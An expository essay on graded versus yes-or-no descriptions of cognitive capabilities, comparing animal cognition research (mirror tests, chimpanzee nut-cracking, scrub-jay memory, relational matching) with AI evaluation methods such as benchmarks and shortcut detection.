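# Graded and yes-or-no descriptions of cognitive capabilities in animals and AI systems

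## Asking whether an animal or a machine has a capability

One of the best-known questions in the study of animal minds is whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in a mirror. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup tested this in 1970 on four wild-born chimpanzees. He put dye on their faces while they were under anaesthetic, then watched whether they would use a mirror to find the marks. They did, and the usual short answer since then has been yes. *Simian Selves* traces the experiment's later use in the courts.

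Saying that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors could mean that all of them do, that most do, or that one of them once did. CARTA's *Self-Recognition of Mirror Reflection*, a reference page from a Californian research centre on human origins, lists a species as passing if at least one member has passed. Kopp, Ebel and colleagues (2021), in *Small Mirrors Do the Trick*, gave mirrors to 47 zoo chimpanzees and saw 20 of them use one to inspect their own faces and bodies. It is true by CARTA's standard that chimpanzees pass, but someone told only that would probably assume that many more than 20 of the 47 did.

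A statement that a capability is present or absent is a *binary description*. A *graded description* gives an amount, such as how common the capability is in a population or how reliably one individual shows it. For example, if a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose or code) finds a correct proof of a theorem in one attempt out of fifty, it is true both that the model can prove the theorem and that it nearly always fails.

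### Who tests whom

Comparative cognition is the study of mental abilities across species, including humans. Psychologists do much of the work, alongside biologists and neuroscientists, and philosophers debate methods with them. According to *Animal Cognition* (2021) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers are as interested in worms, honeybees and spiders as in the chimpanzees and ravens that make the news. Some researchers watch animals in the wild. Others test captive animals because a laboratory lets them change one circumstance at a time, which is often impossible in the field, according to the encyclopedia's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*.

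AI evaluation is the corresponding work on machines. Developers, academics and government institutes give AI systems tasks and score the results to learn, in the words of *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), "what AI systems can and cannot do". The two fields have merged in places. The Animal-AI Testbed, which had 300 tasks in 2019, recreates experiments from comparative cognition in a simulated world for artificial agents to attempt. In 2022, researchers compared those agents with children aged 6 to 10. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children did better at keeping track of hidden objects and working out detours.

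In both fields, a *trial* is one run of a task with one subject. For example, an experimenter who hides food under one of two cups and lets a crow choose has run one trial. Trials and individuals are easy to confuse when results are given as a percentage. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, ran 135 mirror tests on 51 wild baboons. In a data set like this, twenty successes could come from twenty baboons or from only one.

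A *control* is a comparison that leaves out the one thing under study and keeps the rest the same. Crows drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. To test whether they are using cars to crack the nuts, an experimenter can compare how often they drop nuts when a car is coming and when the road is empty, at similar times of day and distances from the nut trees. If cars make no difference, the crows may just be dropping nuts on a hard surface.

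The *chance level* is the average score that guessing would produce, such as 50% with two cups or 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options. In a small sample, an animal that is only guessing can score well above chance and appear to have the capability. If a crow guesses between two cups for ten trials, there are 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong choices, and 56 of them contain eight or more right choices. The crow will therefore get at least eight right about 5.5% of the time, which is about one crow in every twenty tested.

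AI evaluators mostly work with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score is usually the share of items the system gets right. This makes it easy to rank systems but rather hard to say what the score measures. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, contrasts average performance with methods that estimate an underlying ability, or a system's mastery of each of several skills. If a benchmark mixes spelling questions with questions about causes, two models could both score 70%, one because it spells badly and the other because it reasons badly about causes, and the average would not show the difference.

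### Capability and performance

Experimenters cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from behavior, such as a crow tipping over a cup or a model printing an answer. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of humans with machines should respect this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a single test result therefore can neither establish a capability nor rule it out.

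One approach to defining "capability" more exactly, taken in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), treats it as a latent, monotonic property that explains and predicts success across tasks. "Latent" means that it has to be inferred, and "monotonic" means that having more of it never makes success less likely. A capability therefore comes in levels by definition. Voudouris gives an example of the inference in a post for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Engineers have records of a self-driving car on straight and winding roads, on clear and foggy days. From the car's successes and failures, they estimate one level for handling fog and another for handling bends, then use these to predict how it will do on a new road on a new day.

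The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) define a capability in yes-or-no terms. A model has the capability to do something if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts this definition for its discussion of awareness in machines. The reliability requirement rules out flukes, and a further requirement that success not be a coincidence rules out models that have memorised the answers. But "reliably" and "appropriate conditions" are both matters of degree, so a yes-or-no answer depends on first deciding whether a 70% success rate is reliable enough and how much help the conditions may include.

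### When success misleads

In 1892 the naturalist George Romanes described a cat that opened a latched door by hanging from the handle with one forepaw, pressing the thumb-piece with the other and pushing against the doorpost with its hind legs. The cat may have understood the latch, learned the movements by trial and error or, as Romanes suggested, imitated people. Voudouris uses the case because these explanations lead to different predictions about what the cat would do at other doors. A cat that understands latches should be able to open a slightly different one, while a cat that has learned a sequence of movements will probably get stuck. A cat that has come to associate the trick with a brown door might fail if the door is painted another color.

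Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s who appeared to do arithmetic, is the famous case of people accepting a wrong explanation for a while. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recounts that his owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the right answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that Hans was reading faces and could no longer answer when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had a real and fairly impressive ability to read faces, which people mistook for arithmetic.

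Machine learning researchers use the word *shortcut* for such a cue, a feature of the data that happens to go along with the right answer. Image-recognition systems have matched or beaten people at naming objects in photographs, but their accuracy fell sharply when researchers altered the pictures in ways that no human could see. Voudouris and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems relied on superficial textures and patterns.

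Language models have had the same trouble with stories. In one test, a bag full of popcorn carries the label "chocolate", and a character reads the label without looking inside. Asked what the character believes is in the bag, several models correctly answered chocolate, which looks like reasoning about another person's beliefs. Then a researcher made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and the models still answered chocolate. Even extra blank space in the prompt could change an answer. These were models of some years ago, and the result is no guide to what current ones do. It does show why evaluators vary a test after a system has passed it. (The test materials were also online, where the models could have picked them up in training.)

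### When failure misleads

For a time, researchers thought that dogs lacked object permanence, the understanding that a hidden thing continues to exist and can be tracked. In the standard test, an experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly. Later work, which Voudouris and colleagues summarise, suggested that the container distracted the dogs, so they tracked it instead of the reward. Dogs now appear to have object permanence on several independent measures.

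Voudouris and colleagues compare this with the trouble language models had with large sums. A model receives text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that often occur together, rather than letter by letter. "100" may therefore be one token, while a long, unusual number may be awkwardly split into several. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly. In both cases, the subject failed at something other than what the experimenters had set out to test.

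People also fail tests for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. Only two of 82 children in a rural Kenyan sample passed the mirror test. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* connects this result with culture or with how early children encounter mirrors. Kopp and colleagues call mirror self-recognition a universal human trait, and it would be strange to conclude that the other 80 children could not recognise themselves. Low motivation is often suspected in such cases, and an experimenter can sometimes check for it. Anderson and Gallup (2015), in *Mirror self-recognition*, describe a control in which the animal gets a second mark on its wrist, visible without a mirror. An ape that attends to the wrist mark but ignores the one on its forehead shows at least some interest in marks.

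Using a stricter criterion means wrongly crediting fewer animals with a capability but missing more that have it. Graded descriptions based on test results have the same problem, even when they report counts. The figure "20 of 47" is the number of chimpanzees that did something in front of a mirror during four hours of testing, and some of the other 27 may have recognised themselves but not cared. *A critical review of methodology and interpretation of mirror self-recognition research* (De Veer and Van den Bos, 1999) concluded that the differences between and within species were not yet clear enough to settle whether an absence of self-recognition was due to the method or the animal.

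### Degrees, and a recurring deadlock

The idea that minds differ in degree is much older than these experiments. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, however great, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". He thought that "numberless gradations" filled the even wider gap between the simplest fishes and the apes. Graded descriptions of animal minds come from this claim. Darwin was comparing species, though, so this does not show how many members of a single species share a capability.

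Binary questions are still in use, however, and they tend to lead to arguments that don't get settled. In *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, the philosopher Alexandria Boyle (2023) follows one such argument, about whether rats have empathy. Rats will free a companion from a restraining cage when they have nothing material to gain, and sometimes at a disadvantage to themselves. The experimenters took this as roughly the rodent version of empathy. Sceptics replied that, to show empathy, the rats would have to act only when the trapped rat was distressed, and do something else, such as move away, if that soothed it better. An optimist can answer that people don't meet this standard either, since someone may feel moved to hug a person whom a hug will only upset further, and most of us would call that empathy. The sceptic can then say that the hugger is really relieving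 his own discomfort, and the argument continues.

Boyle finds the same thing in AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that commentators agreed no human would have played. Many people called it creative. The program's search through possible continuations supports their view, because it resembles a person imagining how things might go. But AlphaGo could not transfer its skill to even a minor variant of Go, which counts against their view. An optimist may reply that creativity can be confined to one domain.

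Debates about whether an animal or a machine has a capability often follow the same pattern. An observation seems to show that it does. Sceptics point to differences from the human version and deny it. Optimists grant the differences but call the sceptics' definition too narrow. The debate then stalls, since both sides have the same evidence and nobody is sure what would settle the question.

One tempting response is that the quarrel is only about words. Boyle borrows a test for this from the philosopher David Chalmers: ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything. With the rats they plausibly would, since whether a rat would move away if that calmed its companion is a question about rats. Another response, which several researchers have made, is that "do they have it?" demands an all-or-nothing answer when an animal may have some parts of a capability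 and lack others, so that it would be better to look for the component mechanisms one at a time. Boyle sees much to agree with here, but objects that people can find it just as hard to agree on whether a rat and a human share a mechanism. (Her own proposal is to ask whether the two capabilities belong to the same natural kind, a category that a science cannot do without in its explanations.)

Her objection limits what graded descriptions can do. They seem well suited to a dispute in which one side says that chimpanzees recognise themselves because some pass, and the other says that they don't because many fail. Once both sides know how many pass, they have little left to argue about. But optimists and sceptics could agree on exactly how many rats open the cage, and how often, and still disagree about whether any of it is empathy, because the counts don't establish which capability the behaviour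 shows.

Whether binary or graded descriptions better fit the facts about animals and AI systems is a separate question from which kind is more useful to people who have to act on them. Those people often have only two options. In December 2013, a group of lawyers, scientists and policy experts asked a New York court to make the keeper of a chimpanzee called Tommy justify his captivity, partly on the basis of research on chimpanzee minds. A court can only grant or refuse such a petition. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model faces a similar choice, and how much an error rate matters to that decision depends on the stakes. A rate that nobody minds in a system that recommends films could disqualify one that hospitals use.

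## Four ways in which a capability can come in degrees

Some wild chimpanzees in West Africa crack nuts by setting them on a tree root or a flat stone and hitting them with another stone or a piece of wood. Someone who reports that chimpanzees are "fairly good" at this could mean that a fair number of them can do it, that those who can do it usually succeed, that they can crack many kinds of nut, or that their technique is well developed. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

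*Prevalence* is the share of individuals in a population that have the capability. For example, only male bearded capuchin monkeys use sticks as probes, according to *Reliable long-term individual variation in wild chimpanzee technological efficiency* (Berdugo, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). If the females are unable to do this, rather than able but not inclined to, then the prevalence of stick-probing is at most the share of males in the population.

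*Reliability* is how often one individual succeeds when it repeats the same kind of trial. Berdugo and colleagues measured nut-cracking in 25 years of video from Bossou, in Guinea. Their 21 chimpanzees, all aged six or over, made 3,882 attempts, each on a single nut. They got a whole kernel out 83% of the time, broke the kernel into pieces about 9% of the time and failed the other 8%. Since the 83% pools all 21 animals, it is not any one chimpanzee's reliability, and the animals did differ. A statistical model that allowed each chimpanzee its own success rate fitted the data better than one that did not. (The "reliable" in the paper's title means something else. Chimpanzees that ranked as efficient on one measure, such as strikes per nut, also tended to rank as efficient on three others.)

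*Breadth* is the range of tasks and conditions in which the capability shows. *Charting Cultural Variation in Chimpanzees* (Whiten, Goodall and colleagues, 2001) reports that chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire crack five kinds of nut. They can open the softest with a wooden hammer but need a heavy stone for the hardest. Chimpanzees at Bossou habitually crack only oil-palm nuts, which doesn't show that their capability is narrower. *Old age variably impacts chimpanzee engagement and efficiency in stone tool use* (2025) reports that no other suitable nut grows naturally there. Researchers have put out a second kind in some years and a third in one year, but otherwise the chimpanzees have had no chance to show whether they can open anything else.

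*Richness* is how many of a capability's component abilities an animal or AI system has, and how developed they are. Whiten's *The Evolutionary Roots of Culture* describes experiments in which captive chimpanzees watched a demonstration of how to open an "artificial fruit", a box held shut by bolts, a pin and a handle. Some copied the order of the steps, but only after several attempts. They also copied some details of the movements. Two juveniles learned to copy new actions on request. Young children copied more faithfully. Chimpanzees therefore seem to have several components of imitation, but in a less developed form than children do.

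### How the four fit together

A population can be high on one of these measures and low on another. At Gombe, in Tanzania, chimpanzees catch ants by holding out a long stick, letting the ants swarm up it and wiping them off in a ball with the other hand. At Taï they use a short stick and pick the ants off with their lips, which gets them far fewer. Each technique is widespread in its community, so prevalence is similar while richness differs. Similarly, one community might have a single nut-cracker who never misses, while in another every adult cracks nuts but spoils half of them. In real animals, some of these measures will tend to go together. For example, the Bossou chimpanzees that needed fewer strikes per nut also failed less often.

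Prevalence does depend on the others in one way. Suppose three chimpanzees open 90%, 60% and 30% of the nuts they try. If having the capability requires an 80% success rate, one of them has it. If it requires 50%, two do, and if it requires 20%, all three do. A prevalence figure is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how reliably, and on how wide a range of tasks, an individual has to succeed to count as having the capability.

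In *Agents' Abilities* (2020), the philosopher Romy Jaster finds the same dependence in the everyday word "can". She compares it with "tall", which requires less height of a two-year-old than of a basketball player. Someone who drives very badly may truthfully say that she can drive when a car needs moving across an empty car park, and that she can't when it needs to cross a crowded city. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the listener requires more of it in the second.

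Jaster grades abilities by achievement, which is the quality of a performance, and by reliability. We mostly care about achievement in a pianist and reliability in an archer. She uses "reliability" both for an archer's hitting the target more often under the same conditions and for a driver's learning to cope with ice. It helps to separate these, because the archer has become more reliable in the narrow sense, while the driver has gained breadth by becoming able to drive in more conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) treats breadth separately, as a spectrum from "local" to "global" abilities. A tennis player who can serve only on a good court, in still air and without distractions, has a fairly local ability.

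Having an ability does not require perfect reliability. A good golfer who misses an easy putt could presumably have made it. On Jaster's account, which the encyclopedia summarises, someone has the ability to do something if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* examines what makes one golfer's ability to hole a putt more fallible than another's.

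A success rate may still not show how much control there is over each performance. *Ability's two dimensions of robustness* (Kikkert, 2022) argues that exercising an ability requires such control, and that this is separate from being able to perform across many circumstances. Two chimpanzees might have the same success rate at opening nuts, one with well-aimed blows and the other by hitting out wildly until something breaks. Most people would credit only the first with much skill.

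### Three species with the same score

Averages hide most of these differences. Suppose researchers give three species the same ten tasks, and each species succeeds on 50% of trials. In the *erratic* species, every animal succeeds on half of its trials at every task. In the *divided* species, half the animals always succeed and the other half never do. In the *narrow* species, every animal always succeeds on the same five tasks and always fails on the other five.

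Before anyone has seen a particular animal try a particular task, the best guess for its chance of success is 50% in all three species. If an animal chosen at random succeeds on a task chosen at random, the chance of success on the next trial is as follows.

| Next trial | Erratic species | Divided species | Narrow species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same animal, same task | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Same animal, different task | 50% | 100% | 44% |
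| Different animal, same task | 50% | about 50% | 100% |

The figure is 44% because the animal can do five of the ten tasks, and after it has done one of those five, it can do four of the remaining nine.

The appropriate response to a failure also differs. An animal of the erratic species should try again, since it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Evaluators similarly let a language model attempt a problem many times. With the divided species, trying again is useless and the researchers need a different animal. With the narrow species, a different animal would fail as well, so they need a different task.

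Researchers need repeated trials and more than one task to tell these species apart. If they give 100 animals one trial each on a single task, the erratic and divided species will both produce about 50 successes. A second trial on the same task separates them. In the erratic species, about 25 animals will succeed twice, 50 once and 25 not at all, while in the divided species about 50 will succeed twice and 50 not at all. In the narrow species, all 100 animals will pass or all 100 will fail, depending on the task, so researchers who picked an easy one might report that every animal has the capability. Real tests can also mislead, as they did with Clever Hans and the dogs, so estimating prevalence takes more than counting successes.

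### A scale for wild chimpanzees

Researchers who study wild chimpanzees have had a graded vocabulary since the late 1990s. They needed one because chimpanzees behave differently from site to site, and published reports described these differences poorly. Authors often left out how common a behaviour was and seldom reported behaviours they had never seen. Whiten and colleagues, who together directed the main long-term studies, pooled their records, including unpublished ones. They published a short account of seven communities in 1999 and a fuller one of nine in 2001. The nine were at Assirik in Senegal, Bossou in Guinea, Taï in Côte d'Ivoire, Lopé in Gabon, Gombe and Mahale (two communities) in Tanzania, and Kibale and Budongo in Uganda.

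The directors agreed on 65 behaviours that might vary between communities and defined each one. Each director then gave every behaviour one of six codes for their own site. Nut-cracking, which they had split into five behaviours by the materials used, received nearly every code at one site or another.

| Code | Meaning | Example from nut-cracking |
|---|---|---|
| Customary | Occurs in all or most able-bodied members of at least one age-sex class, for example adult males | Stone hammer on stone anvil, at Bossou and Taï |
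| Habitual | Not customary, but observers have seen it repeatedly in several individuals, which fits some degree of social transmission | Other materials, such as hard ground for an anvil, at Taï |
| Present | Clearly identified, but neither customary nor habitual | Stone hammer on wooden anvil, at Bossou |
| Absent | Not recorded, and no ecological explanation is apparent | Every form, at Gombe |
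| Ecological explanation | A local feature of the environment explains the absence | Every form, at Budongo |
| Unknown | Not recorded, but observers have had too little opportunity to be sure | None at the seven longest-studied sites |

To count as a cultural variant, a behaviour had to be customary or habitual in at least one community, and absent without an ecological explanation in at least one other. Of the 65 candidates, 39 qualified. Seven, including using chewed leaves as a sponge for water, had no unexplained absence at any site. Sixteen were not habitual in any community, and the remaining three were absent only where local conditions could explain it.

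Whiten and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 39 depends on how they divided behaviour up. They counted dipping a stick for honey and dipping one for water as a single behaviour because the movements look so alike. They counted all five forms of nut-cracking separately, and treating them as one would have reduced the total to 35.

Whiten also concluded from the survey that it is ultimately fruitless to debate which species "have culture". He preferred to ask to what extent chimpanzees show the various features of human culture. They have many traditions, and each community has its own mix, but they show little sign of teaching or of traditions growing more complex over time. This description of richness is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

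The six codes are a rough measure of prevalence, and sometimes a very rough one, because a behaviour needs to be common in only one age-sex class to be customary. The "rain dance", a display that adult males perform at the start of heavy rain, is customary at Gombe although most of the community may never do it. The codes also don't measure reliability, so a chimpanzee that opens nearly every nut counts the same as one that spoils most of them.

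A bigger limitation for studying minds is that the scale grades observed behaviour, not the underlying capability. Gombe has nuts and suitable hammers, but its chimpanzees don't crack nuts. Whiten and colleagues think the reason is social. In Côte d'Ivoire, nut-cracking stops at a large river, although both banks have chimpanzees, nuts and suitable stones. A young chimpanzee on the side without nut-cracking has nobody to learn it from, so her failure to crack nuts is no reason to think she is less able to learn.

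Philosophers distinguish a general ability from a specific one. In the encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket still has the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability. Similarly, a Taï chimpanzee in a forest without nuts would have the general ability to crack nuts but not the specific one. A Gombe chimpanzee is more like someone who has never had a tennis lesson. Chimpanzees at Bossou take three to five years to learn nut-cracking, so it would be wrong to say that a Gombe chimpanzee can already do it, and probably also wrong to conclude that she could never learn it. Nut-cracking can be "absent" at Gombe even if the capability to learn it is just as common there as at Taï.

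Behaviour can understate what an animal is able to do, even in a community that cracks nuts. Berdugo and colleagues report that females who move to a new community at Taï adopt its technique even when their old one was more efficient. An observer who arrived after the move would record only the less efficient technique.

### Unique to a species, or typical of it

*Uniquely Human Cognition* (Haun, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes traits that are unique to a species from traits that are typical of it. A trait is unique to a species if no other species has it, even if only some members of the species do. It is typical if it is common among the members. Nut-cracking is not unique to chimpanzees, because capuchins also crack nuts with stones. It is also not typical of chimpanzees across Africa, since only two of the nine communities did it.

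According to Haun, exact number concepts are an example of a trait that is unique to humans but not universal among them. Someone who has these concepts can think of exactly seven things, as distinct from roughly seven. Cross-cultural studies have shown that this capability depends on cultural tools, such as words for numbers, which not every human group has. These studies include work on the language and thinking of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people. Researchers had long assumed that all humans share the capability and that it sets them apart from other animals.

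"Only humans have exact number concepts" is therefore true, but it doesn't imply that all humans have them. These concepts are still distinctively human even if some human groups lack them. As with nut-cracking at Gombe, the absence of a socially learned ability in a group is not evidence that its members can't learn it.

Whether a trait is unique depends on which species are in the comparison. Humans are the only primates that imitate sounds, but some other mammals, such as seals, do it too. A trait that is unique among close relatives is called *autapomorphic*. Whether a trait is typical depends on which members of the species researchers have studied. Haun warns that researchers often draw conclusions about humans from psychology students in the Global North, and about other animals from small, uniform groups. Chimpanzees, for example, were thought to be less tolerant of one another than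 other primates are, especially humans. When researchers compared several chimpanzee communities, they found that tolerance varied more among them than it was supposed to vary between species.

### What "chimpanzees use tools" leaves open

Ordinary grammar causes much of the confusion between what is typical and what merely occurs. "Chimpanzees use tools" is a *generic*, a sentence that generalises about a kind without indicating how many of its members fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question "How many ravens are black?", whereas "all of them" or "most of them" does.

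A reader who knows that a generic is true can infer almost nothing about how much of the kind fits it, because there is no fixed percentage above which generics are true. "Dogs are mammals" seems to require that every dog be a mammal. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them, while "Ducks are female" is false, even though there must be at least as many female ducks as egg-laying ones. People accept that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus although about 99 in every 100 do not.

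"Chimpanzees use tools" is true, but Whiten and colleagues counted 20 customary or habitual kinds of tool use at Taï and only five at Kibale. "Chimpanzees crack nuts" is closer to the mosquito sentence. Most people would accept it and reject "chimpanzees don't crack nuts", although seven of the nine communities never cracked nuts. Generics about machines are no clearer. "Language models write working code" could refer to nearly all models or a few, to most attempts or one in ten, and to short exercises or whole programs.

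## Differences of degree and differences of kind between species

Claims such as "apes plan for the future" and "only humans have language" are vague about numbers, and they divide species into those that have a capability and those that lack it. De Waal and Ferrari (2010), in *Time for a Bottom-Up Perspective on Animal and Human Cognition*, argued that comparative cognition had spent decades dividing species this way. Researchers asked which animals, if any, had culture, language or a theory of mind (an understanding that others have their own beliefs and wants). De Waal and Ferrari complained that these all-or-nothing questions set one group of animals against another while the study of mechanisms fell behind.

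De Waal and Ferrari propose an alternative they call "bottom-up", which is to treat a capability as a bundle of components and ask which of them a species has. Many species might share the basic components even if few have the complete capability, and de Waal and Ferrari think this picture fits better with neuroscience and evolutionary biology. Boyle groups their proposal with similar ones by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth (2007) and Eaton and colleagues (2018).

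De Waal (2012), for example, describes empathy as having layers. The lower layers are mirroring another animal's movements and using the same neural representations for oneself and for others. The upper layers, in which an animal takes another's perspective, develop in species with large brains. On this view, a rat that frees its trapped companion might have only the lower layers.

### Taking memory apart

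Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own life, such as attending a friend's wedding. Knowing the date of the wedding is semantic memory, and knowing how to dance is procedural memory. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, report that patients who can't remember episodes from their past usually have trouble imagining their future too, and that both activities use the same brain circuits. Psychologists call remembering one's past and imagining one's future "mental time travel", and have long argued over whether only humans can do it.

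Researchers can test several parts of episodic memory separately, including the ability to remember what happened, where and when. Western scrub-jays hide food and come back for it, and in 1998 Clayton and Dickinson showed that they remember what they hid, where and when. Various rodents, apes and other members of the crow family have also passed similar tests.

Another part is acting now to meet a future need. Scrub-jays learned that one room never contained food and another did. They then hid more food in the room without any, which spared them a hungry morning if they woke up there. In a similar experiment, apes passed up a smaller immediate reward for a tool they could use only later. Children pass tests like these at age four or five.

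Preparing for more than one possible future seems to be harder. If a reward is about to drop out of one of two exits and there is no way to know which, the safe choice is to hold a hand under each. Redshaw and Suddendorf found that children do this from the age of three or four and that apes don't. Laland and Seed are attracted to the idea that this ability sets humans apart, but they say it has limited support and the results have other possible explanations.

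Episodic memory also includes the feeling of reliving an event, such as being back at a remembered wedding. Nobody knows how to test for this feeling in an animal that can't talk, so Clayton and Dickinson called what they had found "episodic-like" memory.

Scrub-jays and apes both seem to remember what happened, where and when, and to act on future needs. Apes seem not to prepare for two possible futures at once, and researchers don't know whether either animal relives its past. Researchers can use this description of how rich the abilities are to decide which experiments to do next.

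Laland and Seed reviewed tool use, problem solving, social cognition and communication, and concluded that no single trait, present in humans and absent in other animals, explains human success. Humans are unusually good in many areas, and their abilities strengthen one another. For example, language lets people tell each other what they expect to happen, which improves everyone's planning. A list of components can miss this, since two species might have the same components but differ in how well they work together.

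### Profiles instead of rankings

If a species can have more or less of each component, its levels on all of them form a profile. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) proposed using profiles to compare the conscious experiences of different animals. Their five dimensions are how detailed an animal's perceptions are, how rich its good and bad feelings are, how unified its experience is at one moment, how continuous that experience is over time, and how aware the animal is of itself. They think it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus, because any single scale would leave out something important. Elephants, for instance, probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual ones.

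Profiles still allow some rankings. Birch and colleagues divide the richness of visual experience into how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it notices and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. A species that does better on all three has richer visual experience overall. If it does better on one and worse on another, they suggest comparing the components instead of overall richness. The more dimensions there are, the less likely it is that one species will lead on all of them. If five dimensions varied independently and there were no ties, one of two species would lead on all five in only one of sixteen comparisons on average.

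A profile of a species can also hide differences between its members. When pigeons learn something from an image in the upper or side part of one eye's view, nearly all fail to use it when the image appears to the other eye. A few can use it, and no one knows why. A profile also doesn't remove every yes-or-no question, because drawing one up for the octopus assumes that octopuses have conscious experiences.

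### Relations between relations

Two years before de Waal and Ferrari's paper, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) made the opposite complaint in *Darwin’s mistake*. They thought comparative psychologists had spent a quarter of a century emphasising the similarities between human and animal minds and playing down the differences. In their view, humans and other animals are biologically continuous, but there is a profound gap between their minds, and Darwin was wrong to say that the difference is only one of degree.

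*Darwin's mistake* locates the gap between human and animal minds in higher-order relations, which are relations between relations. A dog living in a doghouse is an example of an ordinary relation. Seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse requires comparing two relations, and so keeping track of four things. The paper describes this in terms of a "physical symbol system", the computer scientist Allen Newell's idea of a system that builds structures out of symbols and operates on them by rules. "Anna taught Ben" and "Ben taught Anna" contain the same symbols in different roles, and anyone who can understand one can understand the other.

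Many species form concepts of classes and categories, but *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reports that non-human primates often fail when they have to compare relations. Matching tasks illustrate the difference. In the ordinary version, an animal sees a circle and then has to choose a circle over a line. In the relational version, it sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched pair, even though none of the new shapes look like the original ones.

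Children under five often fail too, and those under four tend to succeed only if they have a word for the relation, such as "same". Symbols help apes as well. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can solve problems about relations between relations. Members of the crow family have since passed relational matching tests that used shape, colour or size, though they learned less readily than apes did. Before those results, only apes with symbols seemed able to solve such problems.

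In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) replied to Penn and colleagues that nobody yet knows which early experiences prepare a child for relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might go further than they do now. The findings on chimpanzees with tokens fit this suggestion fairly well.

Suddendorf (2008) thought it premature to reduce the whole difference between humans and other animals to one trait. He also pointed out that the gap looks so large because our closest relatives, the other hominids, are all extinct. If all medium-sized dogs died out, leaving only chihuahuas and Great Danes, someone who had never seen the others might take the two for different kinds of animal. A gap between living species is therefore poor evidence about whether the difference arose in one jump or in many small steps. The gap can still be real,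 because an extinct relative's ability to follow an analogy doesn't give that ability to a living ape.

The crows challenge the strict claim that only humans can compare relations, but they are less of a problem for the claim that humans do so far more systematically and across far more subjects. *Darwin's mistake* is a well-known defence of a difference in kind, but its claim is partly about degree, since the abstract places the gap in "the degree" to which humans and other animals approximate a symbol system.

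### How a difference of degree can produce one of kind

Cantlon and Piantadosi think that Darwin was right and that the differences in kind are also real. On their theory, humans have more information capacity than other animals, but no special module for language, relations or reading minds. Information capacity is the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its systems in a given time.

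Their simplest example is the sequence ABAB. A learner who has seen only AB has no reason to suspect a pattern, and ABA doesn't show the full repetition either. With ABAB, the learner can notice that AB has repeated. A learner who can hold only three items in mind can never compare two copies of AB, however long the sequence goes on.

Such a learner could still do well in some tests. It could predict every next letter correctly by learning that B follows A and A follows B. As with Romanes's cat, success alone doesn't show that the learner has understood the pattern. Changing the letters would reveal the difference, because a learner that understands that the first two items repeat will expect CD to be followed by CD, but one that has only learned what comes after A and B won't know what to expect.

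Cantlon and Piantadosi make the idea more exact with a computer model. A sequence has a pattern that a learner could discover if some rule for producing it is shorter than the sequence itself. In the model, for example, the rule "repeat abb three times" is shorter than the nine-letter sequence "abbabbabb". They gave the model a small set of operations, such as pairing, repeating and reversing, and compared every possible sequence with the shortest rule that would generate it. For short sequences, the rule was generally no shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise. Shorter rules became available once the learner could use more than about four or five items. A small increase in memory at that point takes the learner from memorising particular sequences to finding rules that apply to new ones.

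They also cite a result from the theory of computation. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as the length of its input, *n*, increases, the computer can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, those that need a fixed number of memory states. It can't, for instance, check whether a string of As of any length is followed by an equal number of Bs. The amount of memory involved is tiny, since log(log *n*), with logarithms to base 2, is only 4 for an input of 65,536 symbols.

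The theorem illustrates well how the amount of memory a system has can limit the kind of ability it has. But it doesn't separate humans from monkeys, because it concerns inputs of unlimited length and human memory is also finite. Most people struggle with even a sentence as short as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

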